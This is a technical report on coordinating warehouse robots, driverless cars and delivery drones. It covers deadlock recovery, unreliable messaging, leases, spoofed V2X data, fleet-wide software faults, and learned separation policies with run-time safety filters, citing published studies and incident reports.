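Some operators let deadlocks happen and then undo them, which avoids turning away robots that would have caused no trouble. The fleet manager, the software that coordinates the robots, records which robot each one is waiting for. If following these records from one robot leads back to it, the robots in that loop are deadlocked. A timer detects stoppages with other causes, such as a fallen box. Each robot needs its own timer, because eight robots can be stuck around one block while hundreds of others keep moving.

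To break the deadlock, the manager backs one robot up or reroutes it through an aisle with room. It should move only one robot and hold it out of the way until the other has passed. If both back out and try again, they are in livelock. Recovery also needs free space, so it is least reliable on a crowded floor, where deadlocks are most likely.

### What Amazon's learned models do

Amazon has the largest published models of warehouse traffic. Amazon Robotics (2025), in *DeepFleet*, trained four neural networks on the movements of its robots to predict what the robots would do next. Each learned from between 700,000 and 5 million robot-hours. The researchers then tested 60-second forecasts on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors:

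| Model | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot-centric: each robot and its neighbours | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor: each robot and the whole floor | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Graph-floor: a network of connected places | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Image-floor: the floor as a picture | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

The delay error is relative, so if robots really lost 20% of their travel time to congestion, an error of 3.4% would put the forecast at about 19.3% or 20.7%. That is accurate enough to warn of a traffic jam, but a position error of almost 9 metres is far too large to keep two robots apart.

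These results measure only forecasts. Amazon announced in 2025 that DeepFleet would coordinate its robots and cut their travel time by 10%, but the *DeepFleet* paper does not test that figure. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes the models as already helping to assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but then describes congestion forecasting as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. On this evidence, DeepFleet forecasts and advises, while other software still decides how the robots move.

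*Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Amazon, describes software that automatically adjusts the settings of a conventional planner, which decides how to dig out a shelf that stands behind others. The software slowly raises and lowers a setting, measures whether the warehouse delivers more shelves, and moves the setting in the better direction. In simulations with hundreds to more than a thousand robots, throughput was 5.0% higher on average than with settings tuned for a different floor or fleet. When half the workstations closed partway through, the gain was 8.4%. The software does not choose paths, and its mathematical analysis assumes that separate monitors undo any deadlock.

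*Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) describes another Amazon method, which treats routing as optimal transport, the problem of moving a distribution of objects at the lowest total cost. The method approximates the solution well enough for near-optimal routing at the scale of a fulfilment centre.

A learned component can have more influence without choosing the paths. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide which robots go first in prioritised planning, and a conventional planner then computed the paths. Throughput in simulation was 25% higher on average than with random orders. A bad order can still leave the planner without a solution, as in the corridor, so the system tries several orders and repairs conflicts if necessary. This division of work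 is sensible because a mistake by the network should delay the robots rather than cause a collision.

### The Ocado warehouse fire

A collision between robots can be serious even when nobody is near them. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse of the online supermarket Ocado in Erith, south-east London. Ocado said it started when three robots collided (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 staff left the building before the brigade arrived, and no injuries were reported. The brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, who had the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the first call.

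CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that the Erith warehouse handled up to 150,000 orders a week and that Ocado had to cancel thousands. The damage was limited to a small section, and robots were back at work within days (Ocado Group, 2021). Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) quotes the fire brigade's view that the cause was still unclear. Even if the robots' collision started the fire, these accounts don't establish whether planning, sensors or hardware caused the collision. A warehouse's risk budget should still include fire, because the damage from one collision can far exceed the price of the robots.

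### How ISO 3691-4 protects people

ISO 3691-4, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main international safety standard for robots that share the floor with people. It covers driverless industrial trucks, including automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). ISO has listed the current edition for revision since December 2023.

The standard treats detecting people as a safety function, separate from the route-planning software. If a sensor detects someone in the robot's path, the robot brakes regardless of the fleet manager's commands. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, explains that this response depends on both the detection system and the brakes, and that each safety function must reach a performance level, a grade of reliability based on the hazard. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² travels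 0.45 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking, or about 1.6 metres in total, so its sensor must detect a person farther away than that.

Sometimes a robot has to switch this detection off, for instance to dock at a loading station. Fabrico, a software vendor, says the speed limit is then 0.3 m/s, and that marked zones and warning signals provide further protection.

The fleet manager still has to decide which robot goes first, prevent or undo deadlocks, and make sure every robot gets its turn. The safety function makes this harder because it can stop a robot anywhere for as long as a person stands in front of it, even in the middle of a crossing, where the proof by Lin and colleagues assumes robots never stop. A designer who relies on such a proof therefore has to keep people out of the crossings or plan for a robot that blocks one.

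## Coping with late, lost or false messages and with shared faults

A warehouse robot that loses its radio link can usually stop until the link returns. A car approaching a crossing or a drone in flight has only seconds to decide, and its information may be old, incomplete or wrong.

### Why two agents can't be certain that they agree

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a puzzle about two generals camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at once, but an army that attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a reply. B then won't attack without knowing that the reply arrived, so A must confirm it, and so on.

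No finite number of messages is enough. Suppose the shortest plan that works needs k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. The plan would therefore work with k messages, which contradicts the assumption that k + 1 was the minimum. A plan with no messages also fails, because B never hears of it. The result holds even when every messenger gets through, because the generals have to allow for a loss.

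No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that two robots will change an agreed order of priority together. Suppose robot A has priority in a narrow aisle and the two want to transfer that priority to robot B. Both wait if only A acts on the change, whereas if only B does, both go and they meet in the aisle.

Vehicles that compete for a space only need to avoid entering it together, which is much easier than acting together. To let vehicle B go first, vehicle A gives up its priority, stops, and then tells B. If B receives the message, it goes. If the message is lost, both wait, which delays them but causes no collision. The design rule is that agents must default to the safe choice when no message arrives. An agent enters only with permission, and an agent that has given permission keeps out whether or not it gets a reply.

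The rule protects separation but doesn't ensure progress, so A has to repeat its message. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all six of six attempts fail only once in a million times. But a jammed channel can make all six fail together.

Variable delays also prevent exact agreement, even if every message arrives. Halpern and Moses show that if delivery takes between zero and ε seconds, each further step of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds. The agents can still agree to within ε seconds of each other. With a shared clock they can do better, because a timestamped message lets both act at the latest possible arrival time. Khayatian's intersection manager similarly makes every instruction take effect at a fixed time. Real clocks differ slightly, so a change of plan also has to be safe while some agents follow the old plan and others the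 new one.

### Permissions that expire

If an agent with permission to use a space breaks down before using it, the other agents could wait forever. Data centres have the same problem when a computer crashes while holding a lock on a file. *PaxosLease* (2012) describes the usual remedy, a lease, which is a lock with an expiry time that lets others take over once it runs out.

The holder must stop using its lease before the grantor offers the space to anyone else. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, gives the condition as

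H(1 + ρ) ≤ G(1 − ρ).

Here H is how long the holder may use the lease by its own clock, G is how long the grantor keeps others out by its own clock, and ρ is the largest rate error of either clock. The clocks don't have to show the same time. For a lease of 10 seconds and clocks that may run 1% fast or slow, the grantor must keep others out for just over 10.2 seconds. The holder starts its timer when it sends the request, so a slow reply leaves it less time to use the lease but doesn't reduce the grantor's safety margin.

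Trencséni checked the protocol with software that searches through possible sequences of events, and found errors in the 2012 version. Two of the resulting rules matter for an intersection manager or a drone service:

- A manager that restarts with an empty memory must refuse every request until any permission it may have forgotten has expired.
- A cancellation must name the exact reservation. Suppose a car cancels one reservation and then obtains another. If the cancellation arrives late and names only the car, the manager deletes the new reservation while the car is relying on it.

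Vehicles need one more rule because a car can't stop using a crossing at once, as a computer can with a file. At its last permission point, the car must check whether its permission will last until it is across, and brake if it won't. Beyond that point the car is committed, and the manager must keep the space closed until the car has left, even if the permission has expired. The manager can therefore release an expired reservation if the car never used it, but not if the car may still be using it.

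### How old data reduce separation

Two drones fly towards each other at 20 m/s each, so they close at 40 m/s. If their position data are 0.5 seconds old, the drones are 20 metres closer than they appear. The separation buffer has to cover this distance as well as errors in position and time:

b = v(τ + δ) + e₁ + e₂,

where v is the closing speed, τ the age of the data, δ the clock error, and e₁ and e₂ the position errors of the two drones. With a clock error of 0.1 seconds and position errors of 3 metres each, b is 40 × 0.6 + 6 = 30 metres. If the drones must stay 50 metres apart, the planner has to keep them 80 metres apart on its map.

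A planner can reduce the buffer if each message includes the drone's velocity and the time of measurement. It then moves the reported position forward to the present. The remaining error from delay is at most ½aτ², where a is the greatest relative acceleration, because the drones may have changed speed since the measurement. If each can accelerate at 5 m/s², a is 10 m/s²:

| Age of the data | Error without correction | Error with correction |
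| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 1.25 m |
| 1 s | 40 m | 5 m |
| 3 s | 120 m | 45 m |

The last row applies to drones that transmit once a second when two messages in a row are lost. Correction works very well for short delays but much less well after a gap. Radar can leave an even longer gap. GAO gives update intervals of up to 12 seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 40 m/s come 480 metres closer.

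A specification should set a maximum age for data. Once a drone's last report is older than that, the planner should treat the drone as lost and keep other vehicles out of everywhere it could have reached.

### False positions and vehicles that don't exist

Some messages are false when they are sent, because a sensor is faulty or the sender is dishonest. The standard protection is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but a car with a valid key can still report a false speed.

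In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of false messages in a simulation of 1,870 vehicles. A fifth of them were attackers, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to messages. The simulation had 66 collisions without false messages and 105 with false reports of speed and motion. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s, and the car behind it sped up and hit it two seconds later.

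These numbers probably exaggerate the danger to real cars. The researchers disabled message signing and, whenever a car was acting on messages, the simulator's check for a safe following speed. A working radar would have detected the stationary car. Only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car that was acting on false information at the time. The other eight groups of attacks, run separately, changed the total by between six fewer collisions and ten more. Each was run only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

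The simulation also showed how false information can spread through honest messages. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so car A started to move. A then truthfully reported its own movement, and car B started to move too. A's messages would have passed both a signature check and a comparison with A's true position.

The best defence against a spoofed position is to compare the report with what the car's own lidar and radar detect. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that does this, but that has to treat every position report as suspect when weather or buildings block the sensors, because it then has nothing to compare the reports with. This is the system's main weakness, and a serious one, because a car needs messages most when another vehicle is hidden round a corner.

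An invented vehicle is easy to expose if it should be in plain view. If it should be behind a building, other cars may be able to check. In the scenario of *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), about 3.4 cars on average detected and reported the same object, so a vehicle that only one car reports deserves less trust. An attacker with several identities can fake the other reports, unless the authority that issues keys prevents a car from using more than one key at a time. The same study found that errors in satellite positioning alone could make a car detect vehicles that weren't there, so a system that bans every car that reports a nonexistent vehicle would also ban honest cars.

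Cars can also share what their sensors detect, which lets an attacker send false data that changes where real vehicles appear on another car's map. In simulations for *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), such data made a car brake for no reason on 9 of 12 clear roads and brake late in 4 of 10 cases with a stopped vehicle partly in its lane. The study's own defence detected the false data in all 22 runs, but a defence that missed one attack in eight would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 22.

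A sensible precaution is to let messages make a car slow down but never let them cancel braking for something the car's own sensors detect. This helps prevent late braking but not needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. It also conflicts with tightly packed reservations like Dresner and Stone's, which require cars inside the intersection to ignore nearby traffic. Letting cars brake for what their sensors detect requires larger gaps between them.

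### Reservations made for advantage

A reservation is misleading if the operator doesn't intend to use it. Suppose a delivery company reserves six departure times for one flight, picks the best at the last minute and cancels the rest. Every message has a valid signature, and no sensor can detect the company's intentions. Making reservations expire doesn't help much either, since each one blocks other operators until it does.

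The natural defence is a quota. The traffic service could cap the amount of airspace multiplied by time that an operator may hold at once, and require the operator to use at least half of what it reserves. The company with six departure times uses only a sixth of its reservations, so it would fail the second requirement.

A company that hoards airspace could get around a quota by registering under several names, or by flying empty drones through its reserved boxes. A quota could also penalise a medical courier that has to keep a route open for calls that may not come. Quotas limit the damage from hoarding, but they don't identify who needs the space. A regulator would have to inspect ownership and flight records to find the hoarding that remains.

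### When one fault affects many vehicles

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

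Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the cars mispredicted where the pickup would go because of the lasting mismatch between its direction and the truck's. All 444 cars in the recall had the defect, so any of them might have made the same mistake. Waymo began to update the fleet nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024.

Two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The NTSB's factual reports, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), give this sequence:

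| Local time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 06:58 | Ground crews scan the area and find no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane at a nearby site |
| 09:47 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane, which has not moved |

The crews normally scanned the area only twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a new crane could go unnoticed for hours. Both drones had a planned height of about 200 feet and relied on the same outdated scan. The factual reports give no probable cause and don't explain why the drones failed to avoid the crane by themselves in clear weather.

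The second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first stopped recording data. If Amazon had held all departures on that route as soon as a drone disappeared without explanation, the second collision wouldn't have happened, whatever caused the first. Such a rule need not disrupt service much. If one flight in 1,000 loses contact for a harmless reason and a base makes 200 flights a day, the rule would cause an average of one unnecessary hold every five days. Amazon paused its flights after both collisions and planned to resume them two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

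Amazon lost two drones to a shared fault at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. Both cut power to their propellers in mid-air within four minutes of each other and fell, from 217 and 183 feet. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon's previous model also had two switches that closed when the drone touched the ground. At least two of its three landing sensors had to indicate that it had landed. People familiar with the matter said the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called this misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches. In general, a switch and a laser are less likely to make the same mistake than two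 lasers with the same software.

### The case for identical software

With identical software, each car in a fleet can predict what the others will do, as in the stopping-circle method, and one update can correct every car. Robotaxis from different companies, by contrast, may be unable to agree on which should reverse, as in Austin.

Cars with the same software make the same mistakes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. A storm can put many cars in that situation within an hour, and a risk budget that multiplies separate failure rates would miss this shared fault.

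A fleet-wide correction may not fully fix a shared fault either. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive on before a school bus had switched off its flashing lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the driving software could classify a car yielding to the bus as being in the way and needing to move. The NTSB is investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, including two in January, after the recall.

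Operators can limit shared software faults by updating a few cars first. Suppose an update contains a fault that appears once in 5,000 trips, and each car makes 25 trips a day. A fleet of 444 cars would encounter it about twice a day, but a trial group of 20 would encounter it only once in ten days, which gives the operator time to withdraw the update. During the trial, however, the fleet runs two versions, so the developer also has to show that cars running different versions are safe together. A trial can't help with a fault that has been in every version.

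### What to give up first

When messages or sensors begin to fail, the system should give up speed first, then new traffic, and keep separation and fallbacks to the end. For cars and drones under a traffic manager, a reasonable order is:

| Condition | What the manager stops | What moving agents do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data are late, but within the maximum age | Reordering traffic to save time | Keep larger gaps, based on the age of the data |
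| Reported and detected positions disagree | Tightly packed reservations | Use each conflict area one at a time |
| The manager falls silent | New entries and take-offs | Finish if committed; otherwise stop short, hold or land |
| A fault may affect the whole fleet | All journeys with the suspect software or sensor | Go to assigned safe places and stay there |

When the manager no longer sends messages, stopped cars can proceed under a fixed rule, such as the one for an all-way stop. They shouldn't need a remote operator's permission, because a fault that stops many cars can also overwhelm the operators, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

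The manager can send a regular signal, and each agent can change mode when it stops receiving that signal. The change must not depend on an announcement, because some agents might miss it. If the signal comes every 0.2 seconds and agents change mode after 0.6 seconds without one, a car that missed the last two signals changes 0.4 seconds before a neighbour that received them. Each mode therefore has to be safe while nearby agents are still in the previous one.

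Doubling the distance between drones at the same height cuts the number that fit in an area to about a quarter. If the airspace is already full, the drones can't spread out when their data become late. The operator must either always keep traffic low enough for the wider spacing or have landing sites ready for the drones that don't fit.

Traffic must stop when the system can no longer verify that the agents are far enough apart, or when an unexplained failure could also happen to other agents. A route should be closed after one drone is lost on it, and two similar failures are enough to suspect a fault shared across the fleet. The stop needs a plan, because a hundred cars halting in live lanes, as in Wuhan, create a new danger. Drones with the least battery should land first, and no two should be sent to the same pad at once.

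Developers should also test how traffic recovers from faults. Khayatian made model cars accelerate or brake unexpectedly. Average travel times rose, but the intersection recovered. In the tests of unexpected acceleration, the cars came closest to each other when the fault began at the point of no return, so a test programme should include faults at that moment. Before traffic restarts, the manager has to wait for old permissions to expire and confirm that every space is empty. It should then admit a few agents at a time, because releasing the whole queue at once could overload the system again.

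## Training a coordination policy and limiting what it can do

Rules for late messages and shared faults apply whichever method decides who gives way. In dense drone traffic, rules for that decision are hard to write by hand, because a drone that slows down for one neighbour may get too close to another behind it. Researchers have therefore trained policies to decide who gives way. They have also built run-time filters, which check or correct a policy's inputs or outputs while it operates.

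### The training loop

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, trained policies for two imaginary delivery companies over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each company flies ten drones along fixed routes of about 10 kilometres. The routes merge in pairs at two points, and the two merged streams cross at a third. A drone stays on its route and can change only its speed. Every three seconds, each drone goes through three steps in a simulator:

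1. Observe: the drone receives its own speed, heading, acceleration and distance to the next waypoint. It also receives the distance, speed, heading and acceleration of each nearby drone that will reach the next merge or crossing before it does.
2. Act: a neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each of three actions, which are to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The software draws one action at random with those probabilities.
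3. Score: the simulator moves all the drones forward and gives each one a reward.

The three actions already prevent the policy from sending a drone off its route. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) use the same three actions and explain that they suit certification because the learned part only passes bounded commands to an ordinary flight controller. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) also restricts its policy to speed advice.

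Sharifi and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Another drone within 100 metres, which counts as an NMAC | −1, and both drones leave the simulation |
| Another drone between 100 and 500 metres away | From −0.1 at 100 metres to 0 at 500 metres |
| Each three-second step | −0.0001 |
| Changing speed, or flying close to a speed limit | −0.00001 to −0.001 |
| Reaching the destination | +0.1 |
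| Still flying after 18 minutes | −1 |

These numbers determine how cautious the policy becomes. A drone that spends three seconds 300 metres from another drone loses 0.05 points, the same penalty as for 25 minutes of flying time. A policy trained on this reward should therefore accept long delays to stay 500 metres away from other drones. But it can still score higher by saving three seconds if that adds less than about one NMAC in 10,000 tries.

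After each episode of about 12 minutes, the software adjusts the network by a method called proximal policy optimization. It looks for the network that gives the highest average of

min(ζA, clip(ζ, 0.8, 1.2) × A).

Here A measures how much better an action turned out than the network had predicted, and ζ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Training makes actions that turned out well more likely. The clip function holds ζ between 0.8 and 1.2, so making a good action more than 20% more likely in one update brings no further gain. Without this limit, a few lucky episodes could change the policy drastically. Training took 2,500 episodes, or a little over seven hours, and the researchers repeated it with five random starting points.

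### Central and separate training

All ten drones of one company share a policy. Training pools their experiences to update the policy network, then copies the updated network to every drone. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution, because each drone later decides alone from what it observes. Sharing makes training faster, and each drone learns among neighbours that behave as it does.

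Competing companies are unlikely to share their networks, so Sharifi and colleagues trained one policy for each of two companies, in the same simulated airspace but with separate data. Rewards settled after about 1,200 episodes, so the two policies stopped continually adapting to each other. This result does not show what happens when one company later installs an update that the other's policy did not encounter in training.

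### What the two fleets achieved

The researchers ran 300 test episodes after training. In the unequal setting, company A's drones could fly at up to 45 m/s and detect others 1,000 metres away. Company B's drones could fly at up to 30 m/s, detected others at 750 metres and braked less strongly. In the equal setting, both companies' drones had company A's capabilities. The comparison policy was a set of hand-written rules that accounted for merging traffic and the nearest drone behind.

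| Drones | Policy of A and of B | NMACs per episode | Mean flight time, A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal | Rules, rules | 0.77 | 5.88 and 7.13 min |
| Unequal | Learned, learned | 0.22 | 7.23 and 8.94 min |
| Unequal | Learned, rules | 0.006 | 6.58 and 7.60 min |
| Equal | Rules, rules | 0.53 | 5.05 and 5.05 min |
| Equal | Learned, learned | 0.30 | 7.42 and 7.54 min |
| Equal | Learned, rules | 0.14 | 5.46 and 5.02 min |

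In the unequal setting, two learned policies had 71% fewer near mid-air collisions than two sets of rules, but their flights took about 25% longer. Some of the gain may therefore come from flying more slowly, which a designer could also achieve by changing the rules. A fairer test would compare the policies at the same average flight time.

Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) between drones of the same company fell from 0.50 to 0.05 per episode, but those between the two companies fell only from 0.25 to 0.15. Drones seem to coordinate better when they share a policy than when their policies are trained separately. The paper's table places all the remaining NMACs at the crossing, while its text attributes them mainly to the merges, so a designer can't tell which of these locations needs more space.

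The safest combination was one learned policy with one set of rules. Its rate of 0.006 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode would produce only about two in 300 episodes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is clearly lower than 0.22. A likely reason is that the rules stayed fixed during training, which made the other side's behavior predictable. With equal drones, the advantage was only about twofold. If the advantage holds up elsewhere, it supports letting companies train their policies against a published standard rule instead of against one another.

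### Why "near zero" is still far from a target

Twenty flights of about 8 minutes each add up to 2.7 flight hours. At 0.22 NMACs per episode, the two learned policies therefore had roughly one NMAC per 12 flight hours.

The delivery companies' target is 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, and their budget counts one in 100 passes within 25 metres as a collision. If passing distances are spread evenly, a quarter of the passes within 100 metres are also within 25 metres. The result in Frisco then corresponds to

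(0.22/2.7) × 0.25 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per flight hour,

or about 2,000 times the target.

This result does not predict how often NMACs would occur in real deliveries. The scenario sends 20 drones through one crossing in about 12 minutes, a rate of 100 an hour, far above that of the shared deliveries around Dallas. Nobody deconflicts the simulated flights before take-off, and no collision avoidance system acts after the policy fails. Researchers choose such dense traffic because thin traffic would take a very long time to produce enough NMACs to compare two policies. In other ways the test is too easy, because the drones fly the routes used in training and receive one another's exact positions. The real rate could therefore be much lower than the simulated one or, where sensors are poor, higher than the density alone would suggest.

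Other papers report "near-zero" NMACs, which usually means that the line on a graph touches the axis. The policy that Zongo and Wei tested had 0.02 NMACs per episode when satellite navigation worked well. Each episode had about 65 drones flying routes of about 10 kilometres. At 20 m/s, that is around nine flight hours per episode, or about one NMAC per 450 flight hours. By the rule of three, even 100 such episodes without an NMAC would show only that the rate is probably below one per 300 flight hours.

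### Fairness between fleets

Sharifi and colleagues measure fairness by comparing the companies' mean flight times t₁ and t₂:

F = (1 − |t₁ − t₂| / max(t₁, t₂)) × 100%.

For the two learned policies with unequal drones, F was 80.8%, because the weaker fleet took 8.94 minutes and the stronger one 7.23. The paper concludes that the outcome discriminates against the weaker fleet. But two sets of rules gave a similar F, 82.4%, and company B's drones have a lower top speed, so they might arrive later even with no other traffic. A better measure would be each drone's delay compared with flying the route alone.

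The equal setting gives cleaner evidence because the drones were identical, so differences between the companies must come from their policies. When both companies used learned policies, F was 98.4%, so neither had much of an advantage. When one used a learned policy and the other used the rules, the first company's flights took 9% longer than the other's, and F fell to 91.9%.

This creates an incentive that the experiment did not test. A company chooses its own rewards, so it could shorten its flights by raising the penalty for lost time until its drones yield less. If a competitor's policy then learns to yield more, the NMAC rate might hardly change, and a regulator who looks only at safety would miss the unfairness. A mean flight time can also hide one drone that waits far longer than the rest. The specification therefore still needs its fairness bound, and an operator should have to show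 that its policy meets that bound when interacting with policies other than its own.

### Filtering the policy's actions

An action filter stands between the policy and the flight controller and changes any command that fails a safety check. Most such filters use a barrier function. The one that Zongo and Wei chose is

h = |r|² − D² + α(r · v),

where r is the position of one drone relative to the other, v is their relative velocity and D is the required separation of 100 metres. The product r · v is negative when the drones approach each other, and α, in seconds, sets how much that counts. The filter permits an action only if

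h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now).

With γ = 0.2, h may lose at most a fifth of its value each second. If h starts at or above zero and this condition holds at every step, h never becomes negative.

Suppose drone A flies at 30 m/s, 150 metres behind drone B, which flies the same route at 20 m/s. For two drones in line, r · v is minus the gap times the closing speed. With α = 5 seconds, h is 150² − 100² − 5 × 150 × 10 = 5,000, so it must be at least 4,000 a second later. Each action changes A's speed by 2.57 m/s:

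| A's action | Closing speed | Gap after 1 s | h after 1 s | Permitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 7.43 m/s | 142.6 m | 5,030 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 140 m | 2,600 | No |
| Speed up | 12.57 m/s | 137.4 m | 250 | No |

If the policy proposes to hold speed, the filter makes the drone slow down instead. When several actions pass, it picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. When none pass, it picks the action that leaves h highest.

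### When satellite navigation degrades

A filter that works from wrong positions can approve a dangerous action. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals and can shift a drone's calculated position by tens of metres, and an attacker can falsify the signal. Zongo and Wei tested two ways to protect a policy trained only on accurate positions. In their simulation, an attacker shifts positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and speeds by up to 2 m/s, in whatever way best hides the danger. A number R between 0 and 1 sets how much of this error reaches the drones.

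Both methods start from the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the data. If the designer assumes errors of up to 70% of the maximum, the software shifts the assumed position of each of two drones 42 metres towards the other, so drones that appear to be 200 metres apart are treated as 116 metres apart. The action filter then checks the policy's command against this situation. The observation filter instead gives the situation to the policy as input and does not change the resulting command.

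The action filter barely helped. NMACs stayed close to the unfiltered rate whatever error the designer assumed. At the most cautious setting, the filter overrode almost every command when the signal was good, and the drones were still no safer. The observation filter, with an assumed error of 70%, worked much better:

| Degradation R | NMACs per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
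| 0 (good signal) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean of all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The barrier condition covers one second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and an override can interrupt such a sequence. Their tests of α support this explanation. A large α makes the filter interfere with harmless encounters, because h reaches zero at a lower closing speed. At a gap of 150 metres, that speed is 17 m/s if α is 5 seconds but only 4 m/s if α is 20 seconds. With α at 20 seconds, the action filter left the drones less safe than no filter, while the observation filter worked about equally well at every value tested.

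When the signal was good, NMACs rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode with the observation filter, presumably because drones that react to dangers that don't exist get in one another's way. With 100 episodes per setting, that is two NMACs against eight, and if the true rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in nine. But the most cautious setting also raised NMACs in good conditions, so the effect is probably real.

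Whether the filter should always be on depends on how often the signal is bad. Taken at face value, the figures show that the filter adds 0.06 NMACs per episode when the signal is good and removes 0.17 when R = 0.25. If the signal is good in more than about 74% of episodes and R = 0.25 in the rest, leaving the filter on causes more NMACs than it prevents. A drone could switch it on only when its receiver reports poor quality, but a well-made false signal may not trigger such a report. The earlier flights and speed changes also add time, which Zongo and Wei did not measure. They also assumed that every drone's heading was correct.

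Another remedy is to train the policy on false positions. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a second network while an attacker falsified some of the observations. The attacker chose the errors that most lowered a first network's estimate of future reward. The second policy kept NMACs near zero until about 35% of observations were false, compared with 25% for the policy trained on clean data. When 95% were false, the second policy had about 5 NMACs per episode and the policy trained on clean data had about 18.

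That 18 is far above the 0.67 that Zongo and Wei found at full degradation with the same limit on position errors. The two papers model the attack differently, so an assessor shouldn't apply a result for one kind of attack to another. The attacker modelled by Zongo and colleagues starts afresh every second, and they expect their method to help less against one who moves the reported position away slowly and consistently, as a real attacker would.

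### What the action filter's guarantee assumes

Zongo and Wei see a use for the action filter, despite its weak results, where a regulator demands proof. Its guarantee applies to the command that reaches the drone, however the policy behaves. The observation filter has no guarantee of its own, since it helps only if the policy responds sensibly to pessimistic observations. The action filter therefore has an advantage in a safety case, but its guarantee rests on at least two assumptions that can fail.

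The filter assumes that the other drone holds its speed for the next second. In the example, suppose drone B slows down by 2.57 m/s every second, perhaps for traffic ahead of it. Under its filter, drone A slows down just as quickly, so they keep closing at 10 m/s. After one second h is 2,600 instead of the 5,030 the filter predicted. The filter approves every command for the first three seconds, but by then h is negative, and from then on no action meets the condition. After six seconds, with B at its minimum speed of 7.5 m/s, the drones are 93 metres apart, which is an NMAC.

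The guarantee also assumes that a safe action exists. Suppose A flies at its top speed of 36 m/s, 195 metres behind B, which holds a steady 7.5 m/s. The state counts as safe because h is slightly above zero. But even if A brakes as hard as it can, the gap shrinks to 91 metres after five seconds. The formula contains no braking limit, so it doesn't account for whether A can slow down in time.

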